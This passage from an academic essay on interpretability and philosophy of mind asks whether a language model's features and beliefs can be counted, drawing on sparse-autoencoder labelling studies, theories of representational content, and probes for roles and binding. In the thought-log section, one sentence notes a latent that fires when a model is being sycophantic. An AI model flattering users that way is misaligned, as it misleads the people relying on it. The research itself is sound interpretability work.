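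When the conditions fail, the choice of basis can remain open, as it does for features that always occur together. The level of detail can also remain open if the activations have no exact sparse description. The threshold for acceptable interference remains open in any case, because even with perfect data we could measure how much interference affects each feature but not determine how much is too much.

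Experiments on later layers might settle what the activations don't. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a proof by Liu about functions of the form

$$g(x) = \sum_i \sigma_i(v_i \cdot x)$$

Under certain conditions, someone who can choose the inputs $x$ and observe $g(x)$ with some noise can recover the directions $v_i$, even if there are more directions than dimensions. Each output of an MLP has the same form as $g$, so its outputs could reveal which directions it responds to. However, these directions are the input weights of its neurons, which we can already read from the model. They give a definite number, 3,072 for each MLP in GPT-2 Small, but these are the same neurons whose mixed responses led researchers to use SAEs.

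### The directions in between

Grindrod raises a more basic doubt about whether features can be counted at all. Grindrod defends a holistic view, on which a word's meaning in a language model depends on how similar it is to other words. One could represent such meanings as a network with a node for each word or feature and stronger links between more similar nodes. But an SAE's features are directions, and between any two directions there is a third. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and it is hard to see how they could all be separate nodes.

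Meanings, on the other hand, seem to be discrete. An SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B has a latent for salt and another for air conditioning, and we don't expect to find a meaning halfway between them. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are close together, but there seems to be no meaning between them either. Grindrod concludes that the network of meanings remains possible as long as the space is really discrete, or at least partly discrete. The weaker condition allows for cases like the standard for being tall, which does seem to vary continuously.

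We shouldn't infer too much from these intuitions, because discrete contents could have vehicles that vary continuously. The linear representation hypothesis also naturally accounts for what lies between two features. If $s$ and $a$ are the directions for salt and air conditioning, the direction halfway between them is that of $s + a$, which is roughly what the layer would produce for a text about both. So this direction has a content, but it doesn't need a node of its own.

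This answer assumes that $s$ and $a$ are the basic directions. One could instead treat $s + a$ as basic and describe salt as $(s + a) - a$. This is a bad description because most texts about salt don't mention air conditioning, so it would usually need the extra term. The case is less clear for features that nearly always occur together. The worry about the continuum is therefore a worry about which basis to choose.

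Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible activation vectors is finite, but it is still too large to be a plausible count of meanings. If each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation vector could take just 100 values, there would be $10^{1536}$ possible vectors.

Another reply is that vague boundaries don't show that there are no objects. Nobody can say exactly how many mountains Scotland has, because that depends on how far the ground must drop between two summits for them to count as separate. But Ben Nevis is on every reasonable list. Similarly, if a feature is readable at every reasonable tolerance, we don't need to choose a tolerance to say that the layer has it. The reply also works for the level of detail if longer lists keep the entries of shorter ones. But it doesn't work for the choice of basis, since two equally good lists for the same plane may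 have no direction in common, only the plane itself.

One could instead count only the latents that survive reanalysis. Many of the latents in Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries persisted in every larger one, which would be surprising if the choice of basis were arbitrary for them. This reply addresses the ambiguity of bases, but only for latents that persist. It gives at best a minimum number of features, and that minimum depends on how similar two latents must be to count as the same.

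Dictionaries could also agree because the method used to learn them favours sparse codes. In Grindrod's analogy, someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten equal columns. Many columns will be duplicates, so the same column can help rebuild several words. Anyone who repeated the procedure with the same font and paper would get the same columns, but the columns wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings.

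### Explicit and tacit beliefs

Beliefs raise a further problem because a person may have infinitely many of them. In an example from *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on. She can't plausibly have a separate representation for each of these beliefs. Field, Lycan and other representationalists noticed this decades ago. The usual solution is to distinguish core beliefs, which a person stores explicitly, from tacit beliefs, which she can quickly derive from them. If Cynthia has stored that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, her other beliefs about how many beers there are can be tacit.

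This is a good answer to the worry about infinity, because a finite number of vehicles can support an unlimited number of beliefs. But the essay, which favours dispositionalism, argues that it forces a major concession on the representationalist, who can no longer say that someone who believes that *p* normally has a stored representation of *p*. Suppose that Cynthia's beliefs about the beer can differ in nine respects, such as location, price and brand, with ten possible values for each. That makes a billion beliefs. If she stored even 1% of them, she would have ten million representations about the beer in one fridge, so nearly all her beliefs must be tacit.

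The answer may also count too much as belief. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3. But most people don't seem to believe this until they have worked it out.

It's also unclear which beliefs are the core ones. Cynthia might store that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, both, or neither. The essay doubts that psychologists could find out from response times or brain activity. Researchers who study a neural network have an advantage, since they can change its activations or weights and see which answers change. But if they look for the core beliefs with an SAE, the SAE might have a latent for beer, one for Lucky Lager, or both, depending on its size and sparsity. The distinction between core and tacit beliefs implies that some beliefs don't need their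 own vehicles, but it doesn't settle which basis to use for the vehicles of the others. It also adds some vagueness, because a derivation can be more or less quick.

Dennett drew a more radical conclusion from tacit beliefs. According to *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000), he holds that beliefs need not be internal states that help to cause behaviour, since we ascribe some beliefs to systems that don't explicitly represent them. For example, we might say that a chess program believes it should bring its queen out early because it nearly always does so. On this view, a system could have definite beliefs even if it had no definite number of vehicles.

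### Whether representationalism needs a count

Counting a network's explicit beliefs would require specifying a place in the network, a range of inputs, a decoder and its tolerated error, a level of detail, a basis where several are equally good, and a rule for when two occurrences are of the same vehicle. It would also require a test for which representations have propositional content and which of those propositions the network accepts. Including tacit beliefs would require a limit on how much derivation they may take. Relativity of this kind is often harmless. A census count, for example, is relative to a date and a border.

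Representationalism doesn't require a determinate number of content-bearing states. It requires someone who believes that *p* to have a representation of *p* with the right role, and we can ask whether she has one without counting the others. This is especially clear if beliefs are like maps. A map either places the village north of the river or doesn't, even if there is no answer to how many beliefs it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a worry that the map view ascribes too many beliefs. That is a reason to look more closely at particular ascriptions, which we could also do without a total.

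*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* criticises a more demanding version of representationalism in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this version, a representation is almost always either present or absent, and a rational action results from retrieving some specific beliefs rather than others related to them. The first claim is hard to reconcile with activations that vary in strength. Grindrod asks, for instance, what it would mean to halve the strength of *royal* in the vector for "king". Even a somewhat vague threshold could deal with many such cases.

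The requirement that actions result from specific beliefs makes the choice of basis a more serious problem. Clouseau's belief about the train must be distinct from his belief about the hotel, however many beliefs he has. Suppose one basis had separate directions for the train and the hotel, while another, equally good basis had directions that each mixed the two. Unless something else about the network favoured one basis, the network's activations would not determine which belief Clouseau had acted on.

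## Giving a feature its content: activating examples and downstream use

If two bases fit a network's activations equally well, the way later layers use those activations might still favour one of them. That use might also determine what each direction represents, which SAE training does not. A trained SAE has numbered latents without labels, and because there can be a million of them, researchers usually have another language model write the labels. Most labels describe the texts on which a latent is active. But a latent also affects what the network writes next, and those effects can suggest that it represents something different.

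### From activating texts to a label

The usual procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

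Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted this to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they give 40 short excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating words marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a description. To test the description, a language model uses it to judge whether other excerpts activate the latent or, in a version called fuzzing, whether the marks in an excerpt are on the right words. Fuzzing costs much less than predicting every activation and agrees slightly better with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60). Writing a million descriptions costs about $200.

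The labels can be vague. One latent was active on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", which also fits "climbed the stairs". Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free descriptions with a structured language and find that its labels are as accurate as ordinary ones but more concise and consistent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an AI agent propose competing labels and test them on prompts written for the purpose, which improves on labels written in a single attempt.

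Labels also depend on which excerpts the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest activations alone are specific and good at excluding texts that don't activate the latent, but often miss its weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range of activations cover more of the weaker ones but can be too broad to be informative. Suppose a latent is strongly active for watermelons and weakly active for other fruit. "Watermelon" and "fruit" each describe part of its behaviour, and we can't choose between them without knowing whether the weak activations affect later layers.

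### What a high score leaves out

A label can correctly describe the texts that activate a latent even if the latent fails to activate on many other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a latent, without any label, and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

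They tested 2,061 of the roughly one million latents in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. However, of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per latent, some of the low results will be due to chance. A latent that would respond to 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten, but less than a one in 10,000 chance of responding to two or fewer, so the low sensitivity of the 23 is almost certainly real. The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain the failures either. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its activating excerpts, compared with 83% for genuine activating excerpts.

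Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. "Many" seems too strong for 6%, although the true share could be higher because they excluded rare latents and those that stopped responding when an excerpt was shortened. Sensitivity was also lower on average in larger SAEs. One cause of low sensitivity is absorption. For example, the latent for words that start with S stays inactive on "short".

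A more basic worry is that a latent can have a good label even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. At the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, the random versions had fuzzing scores about as high as the trained model's. At the smallest size, their scores were lower than the trained model's. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

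This control suggests why random networks do so well. Even with random weights, a network gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and enough of that vector seems to survive in later layers for an SAE to find latents for single words. Heap and colleagues found that the latents of random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. A latent in a random network may well be active exactly when the word is "return", so its label isn't false, but the rest of the network makes no sensible use of that information.

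### Labels from effects

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguished two claims one might make with a neuron's label: that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that mention a concept, and that it helps cause what the model does with that concept. The paper tested both for GPT-4's labels of neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), the neurons turned out to have no causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

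Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore write labels from effects. The cheapest method uses the model's output matrix $W_U$, which turns the final activation vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Applying it directly to a latent's direction $v$ gives

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

and the largest entries of $w$ show which tokens the direction would promote if nothing happened to it in between. Their other method takes the layers in between into account. They fix the latent at a high value while the model reads some random prompts, and record which logits change most on average. In both methods, a language model turns the resulting list of tokens into a label.

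One study tested labels against effects by amplifying a latent while the model wrote some text, then asking a language model to use the label to pick out that text from two others written with different latents amplified. Labels based on effects did better on this test, while labels based on activating texts did better at predicting activations, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both.

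Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two labels for 100 latents by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the label based on effects was more general, and in another 23 the labels described complementary aspects. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. In one of these, the latent was active on mentions of notable places and organisations, but the tokens it promoted concerned identity and self-reflection.

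Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain much of this disagreement by distinguishing input features from output features. For each latent, they take the 20 tokens with the largest entries in $w$. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the latent strongly after the words "In my experience," and calculate

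$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. They subtract the same quantity without the amplification. Since Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score is roughly the probability that the token gains.

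A latent for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In samples of 100 latents per layer, the first half of the model had mostly input features and the last third had mostly output features. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

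A low output score means only that amplifying a latent doesn't promote its own 20 tokens. The network may still use the latent in other ways. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" latent very strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". That is a sensible use of the information that the current word is "primary", whereas writing "primary" again would be odd. The latents in the middle layers presumably have uses too, since later layers have no other input.

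### Removing one latent in many contexts

Amplifying a latent can push it far beyond its normal values, so the result shows what effects its direction can have, which may differ from its ordinary contribution. Removing the latent where it is normally active tests that contribution better. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each latent in up to 64 contexts and checked whether the effect was the same each time.

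They used three kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents, and measured the change in the logits for the next token:

$$\Delta^{(c)} = \text{logits without the latent} - \text{logits with it}$$

in context $c$. They computed both sets of logits from the SAE's reconstruction, so that the reconstruction error didn't count as an effect of the latent. Each latent then has a cloud of effects, one for each context. After rescaling every effect to length one, they took the average overlap between pairs. For a latent's effects to count as sharing one direction, this average had to be at least 0.8, and a single axis had to account for most of the cloud.

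They expected the answer to depend on the latent's function. They call a latent value-like if it carries much the same information in every context, as a latent for Paris might. To find candidates, they used a method that selects latents whose values can be swapped between prompts about two cities. The swap makes the model name the other city's country but leaves other facts, such as the language, unchanged. A pointer-like latent supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. The candidates for this type were latents active on at least 90% of examples in one of four tasks: copying, sorting by trigger words, applying invented rules, and translating words. Translation is a mixed case, since the model must also know the words. Removing these latents together lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases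 severely. In one SAE, removing nine of them cut accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other, equally active latents left it at 94% on average.

| Latents | Analysed | One shared direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
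| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |

Only 25 of 10,632 value-like latents had effects that shared one direction, and the pointer-like latents did no worse, with 3 of 239. The effects stayed within a few dimensions for 14% to 36% of the value-like latents, depending on the SAE, but for about 1% of the pointer-like ones. The pointer-like row counts a latent more than once if it was selected for several tasks.

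The requirement for one shared direction is strict. Suppose each effect is the sum of a common part of length $a$ and a remainder that is unrelated from one context to the next. The average overlap is then about $a^2$, so the common part must have a length of at least 0.89. A latent with an average overlap of 0.5 would fail, although 71% of the length of each effect would lie along the same direction. The selection of value-like latents was also loose, picking out 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, which is too many for all of them to be mainly about countries. Still, if effects usually varied only in strength, far more than 25 latents should have passed.

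A latent involved in copying should have varied effects. Removing it should lower the logit for "apple" when the model is copying "apple", and the logit for "car" when the model is copying "car". The latent could serve the same function each time even if its effects never overlap. A label based on the tokens the latent promotes on average over many prompts would miss this function.

### A latent for business rivalry, or for "war"

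Philosophers disagree about what makes a vehicle represent one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including the vehicle's relation to inputs, its effects on behaviour, and its relations to other vehicles. Other theories appeal to structure that vehicles share with what they represent, as when positions on the weekday ring follow the order of the days. The disagreement between input and output labels mostly concerns relations to inputs and effects on behaviour.

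Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that illustrates the disagreement. It is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it leads the model to write about war. They conclude that it promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

According to informational theories, which owe most to Fred Dretske, a state represents what its occurrence indicates, as tree rings indicate age. Labelling a latent by its activating examples tacitly assumes a theory of this kind, which would most obviously make this latent represent business rivalry. But in Dretske's original version, a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain. The latent is sometimes active for other texts, so its activity makes it certain only that the text is of one of the kinds that activate it.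 If that were its content, the latent could never misrepresent anything. Looser versions require only a strong correlation, but the latent's activity is correlated both with business rivalry in the text and with the next word being "war", much as a falling barometer is correlated both with low pressure now and with a storm later.

Dretske later added that a state must have the function of indicating something. It acquires this function if learning gives it its effects because of what it indicates. On this version the latent still represents business rivalry if training connected it to "war" because of this correlation. The added requirement matters more for Heap and colleagues' random networks, whose latents carry information about words and so represent words on the simple theory. Under the requirement they represent nothing, because no learning has given them a function.

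Ruth Millikan's consumer-based theory explains a state's content by looking at its consumers, the mechanisms that use it. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, but snapping has helped frogs survive only when the thing was food. For Millikan, the frog's state therefore represents food, even though a pellet would trigger it just as well. The latent's consumers are the later layers, which training has adjusted to predict the next word. When the latent is active, they raise the probability of "war", and this helps only if "war" is a likely next word. So the latent represents that "war" is likely to come next.

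The two verdicts differ on when the latent is mistaken. Suppose it is active after "The supermarkets are locked in a price", and the next word is "battle". The latent is correct if it represents business rivalry, but mistaken if it represents that the next word is "war". Now suppose it is active in a report about two chess players, and the next words are "war of nerves". In this case it is mistaken if it represents business rivalry, but correct if it represents that the next word is "war".

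Shea has argued that a consumer-based theory also needs an input condition, so that a state must carry information about what it represents, and that the content is whichever correlation directly explains how the system succeeds at its tasks. On this view, the latent's content is probably again that "war" is likely to come next. The correlation with business rivalry explains how the latent predicts the word, but that correlation helps the model only because "war" is common in such texts. This reading would lose its support if removing the latent while the model processes texts about trade disputes didn't make it worse at predicting "war". And if later layers also used the latent to answer whether a text concerns business, the correlation with business rivalry would directly explain some of the model's successes. Neither of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods tests for such uses.

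By the same reasoning, some latents represent something about the input rather than a prediction about the next word. The latent for "primary" raises the probability of "school" in one context, but in others it presumably helps to predict "care" or "election". The common factor in these successes is that the current word is "primary". An early latent with many uses will therefore tend to represent something about the input, while a late latent with a single use will tend to represent something about the output. This would explain the pattern across layers that Arad and colleagues found. On this account, the copying latents also have a content, which is roughly that the word that followed this phrase before will follow it again.

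Informational and consumer-based theories treat low sensitivity differently. On an informational theory, a latent that is active for only one watermelon text in five may still be a perfect sign of watermelons, because content depends only on what follows from the latent being active. On a consumer-based theory, the missed cases matter too, because later layers that depended on this latent alone would miss most watermelons. If the model handles all watermelon texts equally well, something else must also carry the information.

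### Using effects to choose a dictionary

Removing an entry and watching what the network does might let us choose between the six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries for the blue square. If removing the entry for blue changes the network's answers about colour but not its answers about shape, the later layers seem to use blue separately from shape.

This is good evidence that they can. But removing blue from $b + s$ leaves $s$, the vector for a square of no colour, which no picture produces. For vectors that pictures do produce, the two dictionaries give the same predictions. Replacing blue with red in the six-entry dictionary gives $r + s$, and so does replacing blue square with red square in the nine-entry dictionary. The advantage of separate entries for colour and shape is that one change, adding $r - b$, turns blue into red for squares, circles and triangles. If this change always affects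 answers about colour and never answers about shape, the six-entry dictionary needs one rule where the nine-entry dictionary needs three.

If the network had instead learned to treat blue squares as a warning sign, differently from other blue things and other squares, the entry for blue square would be the useful one. It is also possible that one later component reads colour while another responds only to the combination. Williams and colleagues suggest that we should often expect this, because a mechanism can have several levels, none of which is the only correct one. We could then say which vehicles a given component uses, but not which of the two dictionaries is right for the network as a whole.

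The effects we measure also depend on the dictionary we use. Suppose a text about a dog has the vector $x\,p + y\,q$, where $p$ is the direction for pets and $q$ the direction for dogs. As shown earlier, we can also write this vector as $(x + \lambda y)\,p + y\,(q - \lambda p)$. The dog latent is active on the same texts in both versions, so it gets the same input label. Removing it leaves $x\,p$ in the first version and $(x + \lambda y)\,p$ in the second. With $x = y = \lambda = 1$, the remaining pet signal is twice as strong in the second version. Removing the dog latent could therefore make the model less likely to write about pets with one dictionary but not with the other, even though the network is the same.

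We could instead prefer the dictionary whose latents have the most uniform effects, but nearly every latent Hoang and colleagues analysed would fail their strictest measure of uniformity. That includes the copying latents, even though removing them together cut accuracy on the copying task to about 65% in two of the three SAEs. The measure is too strict for copying because it counts promoting "apple" and promoting "car" as unrelated effects. We can see them as the same effect once we describe the latent as representing that an earlier word will come again, but that description already assigns the latent a content.

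So we can't always identify the vehicles first, as Shea tried to do with clusters, and then work out their contents. Someone deciphering an ancient script without spaces has a similar problem, since where one word ends depends partly on what the words mean. The problem is often soluble, because a wrong division tends to produce nonsense elsewhere in the text. For a network, we can propose vehicles and contents together, then test whether they predict both what activates each vehicle and what happens when we change it, in contexts we didn't use to form the proposal. This could rule out many dictionaries. In Clouseau's case, for example, it would favour separate directions for the train and the hotel if a report that the trains were running after all changed one direction and the conclusions that depended on it, but not the other direction. These tests couldn't decide between two dictionaries,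 each with its own contents, that passed them all equally well.

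## From features to propositions that can be held one at a time

Even a dictionary that passed all of these tests might not list any beliefs. A belief is an attitude to a proposition, such as that the water in Paris is unsafe, but most latents have labels such as "Paris" or "contamination", which, like "blue" and "square", aren't propositions. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question how a model's vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. A list of active concepts doesn't determine which proposition is represented, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same concepts.

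### What SAEs could add to a thought log

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought log, a running record of an AI system's propositional attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Such a log for Clouseau would link his conclusion about the butler to his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both.

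An SAE could supply some of the entries. Researchers have to choose a proposition before they can train a classifier to detect it, but they can train an SAE without listing any contents in advance. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, with about 100 active at a time, and one could record which were active at every position in a text. Chalmers points out that some entries wouldn't even be concepts. One latent is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and the same may be true of the model.

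SAEs mainly lack a way to represent propositions. Chalmers allows that a few latents may stand for whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but he thinks it is out of the question for every proposition to have its own latent. There are too many propositions, since just 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs give $10^{11}$ combinations of subject, verb and object, about 3,000 times the number of latents in that SAE. He also sees no clear evidence that SAEs find attitudes such as goals and credences.

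### Who did what to whom

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether a list of active words leaves out who did what. They wrote sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied who acted on whom, who was mentioned first and the grammatical construction. They then trained linear classifiers to detect a person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence.

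One classifier received the whole activation vector, and another received only its "workspace" component, the part that 16 word directions can reconstruct. Each word direction belongs to one vocabulary word and, on average, raises the model's score for that word later on. Across three language models, accuracy was 98–99% for the whole vector but only 57–59% for the workspace, compared with 50% for guessing. A random subspace of the same size did slightly better, at 59–64%. The models therefore had the information about roles, but almost none of it was readable from the word directions. An SAE might do better because its latents aren't word directions, but a list of active words can omit what distinguishes two propositions.

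The workspace may still matter for roles. In one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active word directions at the person's name cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. The model still correctly identified which participant fitted a professional description 92% of the time. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no such effect. The other two models showed no comparable damage specific to roles.

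### Fillers and roles

One way to keep track of roles is to multiply instead of add. In a tensor product representation, an idea that goes back to Smolensky, each word is a filler with a vector $f$ and each position in the sentence is a role with a vector $r$. The representation of a sentence is

$$h = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

Let dog be $(1,0)$ and man $(0,1)$, and let the biter's role be $(1,0)$ and the victim's role $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become

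$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

If we had simply added the four vectors, the sum would have been the same in both cases. To find out who did the biting, we multiply the matrix by the biter's role, which gives $(1,0)$, or dog, in the first case and $(0,1)$, or man, in the second.

This structure would also explain part of an odd result from Dawlah and colleagues. The difference between the two matrices is the product of (dog − man) and (biter − victim), so the direction that separates the sentences depends on the nouns as well as the roles. There is then no reason to expect a classifier that has learned to separate doctors who treat nurses from nurses who treat doctors to work for drivers and passengers. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the classifier on some pairs of people and tested it on another, accuracy at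 the end of the sentence fell to 28%, even when the classifier used the whole activation vector. Filler-role structure would explain why accuracy didn't beat 50%, but not why it fell so far below, which they attribute to how they set up the classifier.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for such structure directly. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and fitted a linearly transformed tensor product to each model's vector for the sentence. The tensor product explained more than 60% of the variance for three language models, where the vector was the activation at the full stop, and more than 90% for three embedding models, where it was the sentence embedding. They also showed that the structure predicts the effects of changing an activation. Given "the actor will see the student.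 the student will be seen by the", a model should answer "actor". Replacing an activation with the corresponding one from a sentence about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". Replacements calculated from the fitted representation had almost the same effects across layers and positions as the real ones.

The good fit is weak evidence that the actor has the same vector in both roles. For the patching experiment, Zhang and McCoy gave fillers 128 dimensions and roles 4. With only 82 words and 3 roles, this is enough to give every combination of word and role its own unrelated vector, so separate features such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object" could have fitted just as well. Better evidence for shared fillers comes from an exploratory experiment in which the representation still worked for combinations they had left out of the training data.

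Zhang and McCoy's results qualify the complaint that SAEs find only a bag of concepts. They used their fitted representation to build an SAE with one latent for each combination of word and role. Its 159 latents can distinguish more than 29,000 possible sentences, and it reconstructed the activations well. A latent for "actor as subject" is not a proposition, but a set of such latents can identify one.

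This works as long as each vector represents one sentence. Suppose a layer adds the representations of "dog bites man" and "cat bites mouse". Asking for the biter returns dog plus cat, and asking for the victim returns man plus mouse. Adding the representations of "dog bites mouse" and "cat bites man" gives the same sum. Roles determine who bites and who gets bitten, but a system that holds several propositions at once must also track which biter goes with which victim.

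### Binding names to facts

Language models seem to keep track of such pairings by tagging activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that when a model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the activation at each name and country is approximately the sum of two vectors. One represents the word, and the other is a binding vector that indicates which word it is paired with. Alice and Laos have matching binding vectors, as do Bob and Peru.

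To find the subspace that contains the binding vectors, they first erased the pairing by moving the two names' binding vectors to their midpoint and doing the same for the countries, so that the model should have to guess who lives where. Then they added a small vector $x$ to one name and $y$ to one country, subtracted the same vectors from the other pair, and measured the average probability $F(x,y)$ of the correct answers. If $x$ and $y$ match, the pairing returns and $F$ rises above one half. The mixed second derivatives of $F$ form a matrix that shows which directions match, and the 50 most important of its 5,120 dimensions were enough to represent the pairing.

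Their propositional probe uses this subspace to read off whole propositions. Separate classifiers detect names, countries, foods and occupations, and the probe attaches each country, food or occupation to the name whose binding vector matches it best. Feng and colleagues trained the probe only on simple template sentences, then tested it on template texts that each stated six facts about two people, and on short stories and Spanish translations with the same facts.

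| Text | All six facts correct | Overlap with the true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 0.78 |

The overlap is the number of facts that appear in both the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. When a random subspace replaced the binding subspace, the overlap for template sentences fell to 0.33. A probe that finds every concept but gets half of the pairings wrong would get this score, since the two lists would share three facts out of nine. The binding subspace therefore supplies the information about pairings that the concept classifiers lack. Many of the errors on Spanish texts came from the concept classifiers, since the food classifier found the right foods in only 58% of those texts.

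The probe has no direction for the relation itself. It outputs that Alice *lives in* Laos because Laos is a country and the texts mention countries only as places where people live. It couldn't distinguish where someone was born from where they live now. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that require this distinction, such as one in which Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, and found that a linear map onto a few dimensions could recover both numbers from the activation at each city's name. If Jose is the second person and living somewhere is the second relation, Berlin belongs to cell (2, 2) in a grid of people and relations.

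The grid also affects the model's answers. When Dai and colleagues moved a city's activation around the plane of the grid, the model's score for that city was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Changing the relation number in a question lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the city identified by the new number. Disturbing the activation in a random subspace had little or no effect on accuracy.

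### Too many propositions

In the work in progress *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov doubts that tags of this kind amount to propositions. Giving Alice and Laos matching binding vectors leaves two separate representations, just as giving two files the same label leaves two files, and the probe, not the network, then combines them. On this view, a network encodes a proposition only if it combines the concepts into a single structure, for instance by joining their vectors end to end. Interventions don't settle the matter either, since a network might use separate features for a chest and a key that merely tend to occur together.

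That last suggestion doesn't fit the experiments on binding. Feng and colleagues paired names with countries at random, so nothing in training could have linked Alice to Laos, and when they changed the tags, the model itself gave the new answer, without any probe. The demand for a single structure also seems too strong. A company's database may keep names in one table and addresses in another, linked by customer numbers, and it still records that Alice lives in Laos.

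But matching tags make it harder to say where one vehicle ends and another begins. If a text also says that Alice is a nurse, her activation, including its binding vector, is part of both the vehicle for her job and the vehicle for her country. Giving her Bob's binding vector should change both facts together, whereas changing the binding vector of "Laos" should affect only who lives there. The two facts could then be changed separately even though their vehicles overlap.

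Tsvetkov also argues that there are too many propositional interpretations to choose from. In superposition, one activation vector overlaps with many directions, so it might count to some degree as a belief that Alice admires Bob, a desire to visit Peru, and much else. If the subject, relation, object and attitude each have two possible readings, there are sixteen candidate interpretations. However, a vector's overlap with a direction isn't by itself a reason to think that the vector represents what that direction represents. If few features are active and the overlaps between feature directions are small enough, the vector has only one sparse code, and experiments on the vector's effects could rule out many of the remaining interpretations.

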